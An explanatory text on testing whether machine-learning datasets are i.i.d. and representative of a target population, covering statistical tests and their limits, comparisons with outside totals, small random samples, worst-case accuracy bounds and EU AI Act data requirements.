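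### Choosing a rule in advance

Von Mises' selection rules also suggest a practical check. An analyst can choose a rule in advance, such as "records from night shifts", and compare how often the outcome occurs in the selected records and in the rest.

Von Mises defined randomness for infinitely long sequences. In a finite file, the frequencies will nearly always differ a little by chance, and the analyst has to allow for that. Suppose a hospital file shows infections in 240 of 2,000 night-shift records (12%) and in 720 of the 8,000 other records (9%). If selecting night shifts made no difference, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.74 points. The actual gap of 3 points is about four standard errors, so the analyst can conclude that the file is not random relative to night shifts.

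The analyst has to choose the rule before looking at the outcomes, because afterwards it is possible to find a rule that makes any file look non-random. For example, the rule "records 4, 17 and 23" might pick out three infected patients. Even with sensible rules, an analyst who tries 20 unrelated ones has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 from random data. Derr and Williamson point out that an analyst can also cheat by choosing only rules that the data will pass, which makes non-random data look random.

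Patients who arrive at night may really have more infections than those who arrive by day, so a gap between the two does not mean that anyone collected the records badly. But it does mean that the share of night records affects the overall infection rate. Suppose the records represent each shift fairly and 20% of them come from nights. If nights also account for 20% of the hospital's patients, the file gives the correct overall rate. If they account for 40%, the file gives a rate of 9.6% when the true one is 10.2%.

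### Shuffled and sorted files

Tests that look for patterns in the order of a file stop working once somebody shuffles it. A shuffled file is exchangeable by construction, so it passes such tests except for the occasional false alarm. The order of the Postal Service digits gave overwhelming evidence against exchangeability, and shuffling the digits once removed that evidence. Cummings and colleagues warn that shuffling makes data look i.i.d. without making them represent the population. The check on night shifts still works after shuffling because it uses a recorded feature instead of the order.

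Even after shuffling, data can show signs that they are not i.i.d. Suppose a file contains exactly 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs. Independent draws would produce an exact tie less than 1% of the time, whatever the share of cats in the population. The tie therefore suggests that somebody filled quotas. Vovk uses a similar example to show that a finite sequence can be exchangeable but not look i.i.d. at all.

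A failed test does not prove that a sample is bad. If a researcher draws 1,000 names from the town register by lottery and then sorts them by age, the file will fail any test for random order, even though it represents the town. The same will happen if a developer draws 500 scans by lottery from each of two hospitals and stores them one hospital after the other. Because the developer knows every scan's chance of selection, they can still calculate the model's accuracy correctly.

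### Small samples, huge samples and harmless differences

A p-value above 0.05 may only mean that there were too few cases. The chance that a test detects a real difference is its *power*. For the classifier test, let n be the number of test cases and ε the amount by which the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 50%. At the usual threshold, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives

power ≈ Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(0.25 − ε²)),

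where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution.

| Test cases | Power if the classifier's true accuracy is 52% | Power if it is 50.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 7% |
| 10 million | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With 100 cases, a researcher would miss the larger difference nine times in ten. With 10 million, even an accuracy of 50.1% is statistically significant. The best possible classifier would have this accuracy if 0.2% of the new cases were of a kind absent from the old data and the rest followed the same distribution as the old data. A model that fails on all of that 0.2% would still be good enough to sort holiday photographs, but it would fail 20 times as often as the safety standard mentioned earlier allows. The p-value is the same for both uses, so a developer can't use it to judge whether the difference matters.

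Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between MNIST's training and test images, which researchers usually treat as i.i.d. The 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but this hardly affects how well a model classifies them. By contrast, every model lost accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set for CIFAR-10, and two-sample tests cited in *AutoSciDACT* (2025) found strong evidence of a difference between the two datasets.

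To find out whether a difference is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having experts label the new cases that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the model's accuracy on them. This needs few labels and can expose a serious problem quickly. But these cases are the most unusual, so the model may be far less accurate on them than on the new data as a whole.

Some departures from i.i.d. cannot be detected with any amount of data. *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2009) proves that no test can check independence against every possible form of dependence. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of two hospitals, then fills a file with random records from that hospital. If the result of the toss is unknown, the records are dependent, because each one is evidence about which hospital supplied the others. Yet the file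 looks exactly like independent draws from one hospital. In *Limits of Econometrics*, Freedman still recommends using such checks more often, but warns that they usually work well only against a restricted class of faults.

### I.i.d. data from the wrong population

No test that uses only the dataset can detect an i.i.d. sample from the wrong population. Let P be the distribution in the target population and Q the distribution among the cases that had a chance to enter the dataset and did. In the town, 40% of people exercise under P and 60% of volunteers do under Q. Suppose the dataset consists of n independent draws from Q. The argument has four steps:

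1. A test of the i.i.d. assumption is a rule that takes the dataset, and perhaps some random numbers, and either raises an alarm or doesn't.
2. The analyst doesn't know which distribution the data come from. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% must therefore raise an alarm at most 5% of the time for i.i.d. data from *any* distribution. Vovk builds this requirement into the definition of a valid test.
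3. Q is one of those distributions.
4. The test therefore raises an alarm at most 5% of the time on the biased data, however different Q is from P and however large n is.

Testing directly for unrepresentative data, instead of checking whether the data are i.i.d., doesn't help. Imagine a second town where 60% of people exercise and the whole population matches the first town's volunteers in every other recorded respect. A researcher there draws 1,000 people at random, while in the first town 1,000 people answer the notice. Both files consist of 1,000 independent draws from Q (ignoring the slight dependence from drawing without replacement), so any given file is as likely to come from one town as the other.

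Any test that uses only the file must therefore reject the hypothesis of random sampling equally often in both towns. If it wrongly rejects the random sample only 5% of the time, it also detects the biased one only 5% of the time. More data or a more powerful computer can't change this, because the towns differ only in the people who are missing from the first file.

The argument applies to the nearest-neighbour test, the general i.i.d. test and the betting test. It also applies to two-sample tests between parts of the same dataset, since both parts follow Q. A two-sample test can reveal the bias only if the second sample comes from the target population, for example if somebody draws a few hundred names from the first town's register and asks those people whether they exercise.

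## What can be checked with information from outside the dataset?

Asking a random sample of a few hundred people on the town register whether they exercise takes time and money. Records of how the data were collected and official population figures often already exist and are cheaper to use. They provide weaker evidence than a random sample, but a developer who checks them first may find sampling bias before paying for any new labels.

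### Records of how the data were collected

A developer has to start by writing down the target population precisely enough to tell which data are missing. For example, "all chest scans that hospitals A and B will take next year" is precise enough, but "chest scans" is too vague. The UK Statistics Authority's *Ethical considerations in the use of Machine Learning for research and statistics* advises analysts to make training data "as representative of the correct population as possible", which they can only do once the correct population has been defined. The authority also suggests discussing a project with colleagues who don't work on it, which is useful here because they are more likely to ask where the data came from.

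The next step is to trace how a case gets from the population into the file and to count the losses on the way. For the two hospitals, the count might look like this:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans taken in a year | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Scans in the digital archive | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Scans with complete records | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance of entering the dataset | 80% | 5% |

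A scan from A was 16 times as likely to enter the dataset as a scan from B. The archive managers could supply the numbers behind this ratio by email, without opening a scan. They could also explain how B chose its 5,000. If B digitised only the files of patients who went home within a week, severe cases had almost no chance of entering the dataset, and weighting the remaining scans can't make up for their absence.

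Some people who are ill don't see a doctor, so they are missing from the top row of such a table. Their absence matters for a claim about how common a disease is in the town, but not for a program that will only read hospital scans.

Records like these also help readers interpret trials of AI systems. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a trial at a public organisation in which staff volunteered and mostly got the task they preferred, either a document task or a data task. The data task attracted a higher share of technical and data specialists than the organisation has overall, which the paper suggests is one reason the control group did so well on it. The organisers had considered assigning tasks at random but feared that more people would drop out. Readers can allow for this self-selection only because the paper describes how people entered each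 group.

Choosing sites deliberately has a similar limit. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes a pilot in four UK planning authorities selected to represent a range of planning environments. Results from these four can show whether a system copes with different settings, but they can't give a margin of error for all the other authorities because the four weren't chosen at random.

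### Comparing the data with official totals

A census or a patient registry gives the share of a population that is female, over 65 or living in the countryside. Statisticians call these single-variable totals *margins*. Comparing them with the same shares in a dataset takes little time, and the most useful result is the ratio between the two. In the Facebook vaccination survey, for example, people with no education beyond high school made up about half as large a share of the sample as of the adult population.

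A clear mismatch with outside figures shows that the dataset is not a simple random sample of the population. A match is much less informative, because a dataset can match the population on each characteristic separately but not on combinations of them. Suppose half of a town's adults are women and half are under 50. A dataset made up of equal numbers of young men and older women matches both proportions but includes none of the town's young women.

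A sample that also matches the combinations can still give a wrong result. Suppose the researcher who put up the notice about exercise keeps recruiting until the volunteers match the register on every combination of age and sex. If 40% of each group exercise, and people who exercise are 2.25 times as likely to volunteer, then 60% of the volunteers in each group will exercise. The overall result will still be 60% instead of the true 40%.

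A total closely related to the outcome is a better check. If 10% of the town's adults belong to a gym but 15% of the volunteers do, the researcher has good reason to suspect that the notice attracted active people. Pew's 28 benchmarks and the CDC's count of vaccine doses were useful for the same reason.

Regulators also compare margins to look for discrimination. In mid-2026 the Dutch standards body NEN published NTA 8047. According to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026), it sets out methods for testing for potential discrimination in profiling algorithms, which pick out citizens for checks or support. TNO, a research institute that helped write the guideline, describes one of the minimum requirements in *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026). If 10% of the population has a migration background, a similar share of the people the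 algorithm selects should have one. The organisation must justify or correct any significant deviation.

This comparison is easy to make, but matching shares can hide a serious problem. Suppose an algorithm flags 500 benefit recipients for inspection, and 50 of them have a migration background, which is the expected 10%. Inspectors then find violations in 5 of those 50 cases and in 225 of the other 450. The algorithm wrongly flagged 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. This difference is visible only in the inspection results.

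### A small random sample from the target population

A developer who can pay for labels can measure accuracy directly. The hospitals list every scan they took last month, the developer draws 400 at random, and experts label them. In the original example, the model should get about 300 right, for an accuracy of 75%, plus or minus 4.2 percentage points. The old test set of 10,000 scans gave 90%, plus or minus 0.6 points. The new test has a wider margin because it uses 25 times fewer scans, but its estimate should be close to the model's true accuracy on the hospitals' scans.

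| Scans drawn at random | Margin of error if accuracy is 75% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.5 points |
| 400 | ±4.2 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 points |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many labels. A developer who only wants to know whether to believe the 90% score needs fewer. If the true figure is 75%, a test on 100 random scans will reject the old score at the usual 5% significance level about 99 times out of 100.

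Choosing scans at random protects the result only if the experts label nearly all of them. Suppose they can't agree on 40 of the 400 scans, and the model gets 270 of the remaining 360 right. Its accuracy on the labelled scans is 75%, but the unlabelled ones are probably the hard ones. Accuracy on the full sample could be anywhere from 67.5%, if the model is wrong on all 40, to 77.5%, if it is right on all of them. Reporting that range is more honest than leaving out the 40 scans without saying so.

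A small sample also can't measure accuracy precisely for small groups, and rare failures are even harder to measure. A group that makes up 5% of the patients will supply about 20 of the 400 scans, enough to measure the model's accuracy for that group only to within about 19 points. If the model passes all 400 tests, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 0.75% of the time, which isn't enough to show that it meets a safety limit of one failure in 10,000.

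### Random samples before public-sector pilots

Public bodies often begin with data about their existing practice and then try out a model on real citizens in a pilot. *Random Sample as a Pre-pilot Evaluation for AI in Public Sector* proposes a step in between. Its example is a fictional agency that wants a model to choose which welfare recipients to inspect for fraud. The agency's records contain results only for people whom an inspector picked or a neighbour reported. As with the patients whom nobody tested for heart disease, the agency doesn't know what it would have found among the others. The proposed procedure is:

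1. Pick 100 recipients by lottery and inspect them in the usual way.
2. Ask other inspectors which of the 100 they would have chosen to visit.
3. Run the model on the same 100 and note which ones it gives a high risk score.
4. Compare both sets of choices with what the inspections found.

The agency learns how many cases of fraud the model and the inspectors would each have caught or missed, and how many honest people each would have chosen for a visit. Only the lottery decides who gets a visit, so nobody is harmed by the untested model's mistakes.

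The lottery also shows whether either method beats chance. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Toetsingskader Risicoprofilering* (2025), a Dutch framework for assessing risk profiling, states that nobody has shown that profiling always works better than random checks. It puts the burden of proof on the enforcing agency in each case. The *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), published by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, mentions the random sample in a chapter title.

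A hundred random inspections are enough for a rough estimate of the fraud rate, but not for a precise estimate of how much fraud the model detects. According to the proposal, about 50 inspections can estimate a fraud rate near 10% to within 8 points. But those 50 will include only about five cases of fraud, which the proposal describes as too few to study the minority who commit it. With 100 inspections there will be about ten. If the model would have flagged six of the ten, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Estimating that rate to within 10 points would take more than 900 inspections. The agency could inspect extra people from small demographic groups, but then it would be choosing whom to inspect partly by group membership, which it wanted to avoid.

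The proposal discusses other drawbacks. An agency may find less fraud during the weeks of random visits if its usual methods beat chance, which it often doesn't know. Inspectors may work less carefully when they know that a lottery picked the case, which would bias the results towards finding no fraud. Some people will feel accused even if a letter explains that the choice was random. The argument that the procedure is safe therefore depends on people finding a random inspection fairer and less burdensome than one based on suspicion. The proposal states this as an assumption and includes no trial results. It makes a good case for measuring before deploying, but agencies would still have to find out how much they lose by doing so.

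### Bounds when nobody can draw a sample

Sometimes a random sample is out of reach, because privacy rules forbid it or the cases lie in other countries. A developer can then ask how wrong the test score could be. Suppose the test data are a fair sample of 80% of the target population, and the model gets 90% of them right. Nothing is known about the other 20%. The part of the population that the model is known to get right is

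0.8 × 90% = 72%.

If a dataset leaves out a fifth of the population and a model is 90% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is between 72%, if it fails on every missing case, and 92%, if it succeeds on all of them. The range is always as wide as the missing share of the population, and more test data of the same kind don't narrow it. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this type in the late 1980s.

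These bounds are useful when the data cover most of the population. But in the earlier two-hospital example, the test scans were 1% of the target population, so the same calculation gives a range from 0.9% to 99.9%.

A developer can also start from the accuracy the model needs and calculate how well it must do on the missing cases. If it needs an overall accuracy of at least 85%, it must get at least 65% of the missing cases right, since 72% + 0.2 × 65% = 85%. People who know the missing cases can often judge whether that is plausible. For example, 65% is easy to reach if the missing fifth consists of patients at a similar hospital, but a developer shouldn't assume the model will reach it if they are children and the model has seen only adults.

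### A tighter bound from the causes of selection

Liu and colleagues derive a bound that uses more of what a developer knows. They assume that the developer has no labelled cases from the target population but has the following:

- a dataset that records the features, the labels and everything that influenced who got in,
- individual data from the target population on at least one of those influences, such as age or income in a census,
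- the mean and variance of every other variable in the target population.

Let K stand for the influences with individual population data and R for the remaining ones. The method multiplies the loss on each case in the dataset by two factors:

average loss in the population ≤ average over the dataset of (w × φ × loss).

The first factor is an importance weight for the known influences,

w = P(K) / P(K | S = 1).

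The second allows for the worst that the remaining influences could do. It is

φ = [largest value of P(X, Y | K, R = r, S = 1) over all r] / P(X, Y | K, S = 1).

Among cases in the dataset with the same K, φ compares how common this kind of case is in the group where it is most common with how common it is overall.

In the example of the two hospitals, the known influence is the hospital, with weights of 0.25 for A and 4 for B. Suppose that being an inpatient also affected which scans entered the dataset, and that the model's only mistakes are missing small tumours. At A, it misses a tumour in 5% of scans from both inpatients and outpatients, so φ is 1. At B, it misses one in 20% of outpatients' scans and 60% of inpatients' scans. The overall figure for B is 30%, because only a quarter of its scans in the dataset come from inpatients. A missed tumour from B therefore gets φ = 60/30 = 2.

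The dataset has 400 mistakes from A and 600 from B. Their weighted total is

400 × 0.25 × 1 + 600 × 4 × 2 = 4,900,

or 49% of the 10,000 scans. The model's accuracy in the target population is thus at least 51%. Weighting by hospital alone would give 75%. If half of B's real patients are inpatients, the true accuracy is 67%, between the two.

The bound holds because B's overall rate of missed tumours is an average of the rates for inpatients and outpatients, and an average can't be higher than the highest rate in it. With several kinds of mistake, the method finds the worst group separately for each kind. The bound can then be higher than the loss in any real group, and in principle it can be too high to be useful.

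A developer often doesn't know which variables make up R. To find candidates, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating each case's chance of selection so that the weighted dataset matches the population's means or variances. Variables that clearly contribute to these estimates are candidates for R. The population statistics are used only for this search. The bound is then calculated for the worst case, without using how common each group really is.

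#### Assumptions

The derivation requires a loss that is never negative, which is true of most measures of error. The other two assumptions are much stronger and resemble the conditions for importance weighting. One is that, among cases with the same K and R, selection does not depend on the features or the label. The loan officer's unrecorded impressions would violate this assumption. The other is that every kind of case has some chance of entering the dataset, which would be false if a hospital digitised only its mild cases.

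Liu and colleagues offer three diagnostics, which check whether the dataset and the population overlap in their estimated chances of selection, whether a few cases receive most of the weight, and whether cases with the same suspected influences still differ according to their chance of selection. These checks can reveal that the method was applied badly, but passing them doesn't prove that it was applied well, because they too depend on having identified the right influences.

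#### Results

The main test used 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American research programme that collects health data, as the target population. The researchers simulated a selection that depended on factors such as income and insurance, trained models on the selected records to predict various illnesses, and compared the bound with the models' true loss on all participants. They measured *log loss*, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what happened. A model that always predicts a probability of 50% has a log loss of 0.69.

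The bound was valid in 97% of these tests, allowing for a small tolerance. It was 0.06 above the true loss on average, and at most 0.17 above it in 95% of tests. On fully artificial data, it was valid 90% of the time. It failed most often when the dataset was small or selection was strong, because the dataset then had no examples of some kinds of cases.

Liu and colleagues compare this upper bound with methods that weight the data to match known totals. In the All of Us tests, those methods gave a figure at least as high as the true loss only 74% to 82% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the weighting methods are designed to estimate the true loss, so they should come out too low in many tests, whereas an upper bound should almost never do so. Their average error was only about 0.01, so a developer who wants a best guess might reasonably prefer them. The bound should be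 preferred when the priority is to avoid underestimating the loss.

These tests also favoured the bound, because the researchers chose the selection rule and made it depend on recorded variables. A second experiment used real selection, with MIMIC-IV, a dataset of more than 200,000 patients from one American hospital, as the sample and All of Us again as the target. For models that predict high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound was close to the true loss and did much better than the other methods. Nobody could check the result for deaths in hospital, because All of Us lacked some of the data.

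The experiment covers only two tasks. It also uses All of Us as a nationally representative sample, but people join All of Us voluntarily, so it has its own selection problem. The "true" loss is therefore the loss among volunteers, which could differ from the loss among all Americans.

The method is best suited to fairly simple models and to data with a modest number of categories, such as age bands and diagnoses. Liu and colleagues leave large language models and separate bounds for subgroups to future work, and they acknowledge that the bound varies a lot from sample to sample. In the All of Us tests, its weights were so uneven that, by Kish's formula, the weighted dataset was only as precise as one about 26 times smaller.

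### What documentation standards and the law require

Every check so far depends on a record of where the data came from. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that this matters more for machine learning than for ordinary software because data, rather than written instructions, determine most of what a trained model does. The white paper, written by engineers who work on aircraft, trains and cars, lists data quality and representativeness among seven main challenges for certification.

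Researchers have drawn up several standards for such records. Datasheets for datasets are questionnaires in which the makers of a dataset describe, among other things, how they collected it and what larger set it comes from. Reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge the risk of bias in medical prediction models, including bias from the choice of patients. STANDING Together is a set of recommendations for describing who is and isn't in a health dataset. All three call for a description of the sampling, but even a full description doesn't correct a biased sample.

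In the European Union, part of this is becoming law. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, the current text of the AI Act's rules on data, the datasets behind high-risk systems must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose. They must also take account of the place and setting of use, as far as that purpose requires. Developers have to manage:

- the way they collect data and where the data come from,
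- the assumptions they make about what the data measure and represent,
- possible biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination,
- gaps in the data that stand in the way of compliance, and how to close them.

The requirement about assumptions matters because a developer who writes only that the data are i.i.d. has said nothing about what they represent. But Article 10 doesn't define "sufficiently" or mention random samples or margins of error. Because the standard depends on the product's intended purpose, a company can apparently comply either by collecting more data or by narrowing that purpose.

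High-risk systems include programs that sort job applications, mark exams or score people for credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. As of December 2026, the rules for these systems are due to take effect on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so companies don't yet have an official standard for how representative training data must be.

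The law that made these changes, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also removes an obstacle to comparing margins. A developer can't check whether a dataset has too few people from an ethnic minority if nobody has recorded ethnicity, and privacy law restricts such records. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The new law extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

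#### Are the standards followed?

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so nobody can measure compliance with them. The Dutch guideline is voluntary and a few months old. TNO says 35 organisations, including the tax administration, worked on it, which suggests interest but isn't evidence of use.

The medical AI studies that Chen et al. and Kaushal et al. reviewed often lacked basic details, such as where the patients came from. These gaps show why standards like PROBAST+AI and STANDING Together were needed, but most of the studies appeared too early to show whether the standards have helped.

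Independent evaluations of AI that public bodies have deployed are also comparatively scarce, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency's system using five years of real decisions. A study of Germany's employment service, for example, used real administrative data but evaluated models that the service had never deployed. Without independent audits of deployed systems, outsiders mostly have to trust a developer's documentation.

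### A practical order for the checks

A developer can run the checks in order, starting with those that take the least time and money, and stop when the results are clear enough to make the decision.

1. **Write down the claim.** State which cases it covers, where and over what period.
2. **Trace the route into the dataset.** Count the losses at each stage and list the kinds of case that had no chance of entering. No weighting can replace these, so the developer must either collect some or leave them out of the claim.
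3. **Compare the data with outside totals.** Include at least one total that is closely related to the outcome. If the gaps concern recorded features, weights may correct them. If there are no gaps, continue anyway.
4. **Label a random sample of the target population.** A hundred cases will expose a large error, and 400 will measure accuracy to within 5 points. If the result contradicts the old test score, report the new one.
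5. **If no sample is possible, calculate a range.** Start with the simple worst case and work out how badly the model would have to do on the missing cases to be unacceptable. If the dataset records the likely causes of selection, try the tighter bound as well.
6. **If the range includes results that nobody could accept, narrow the claim.** "Accurate on scans from hospital A" may be all that the data support.

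Narrowing the claim is better than trying to fix the data when the model will be used only where the data came from, or when the missing cases are so different that any correction would be guesswork. It takes almost no effort, but it works only if people also limit where they use the model. For example, a manual that limits the claim to hospital A won't protect patients at hospital B if B buys the model anyway.
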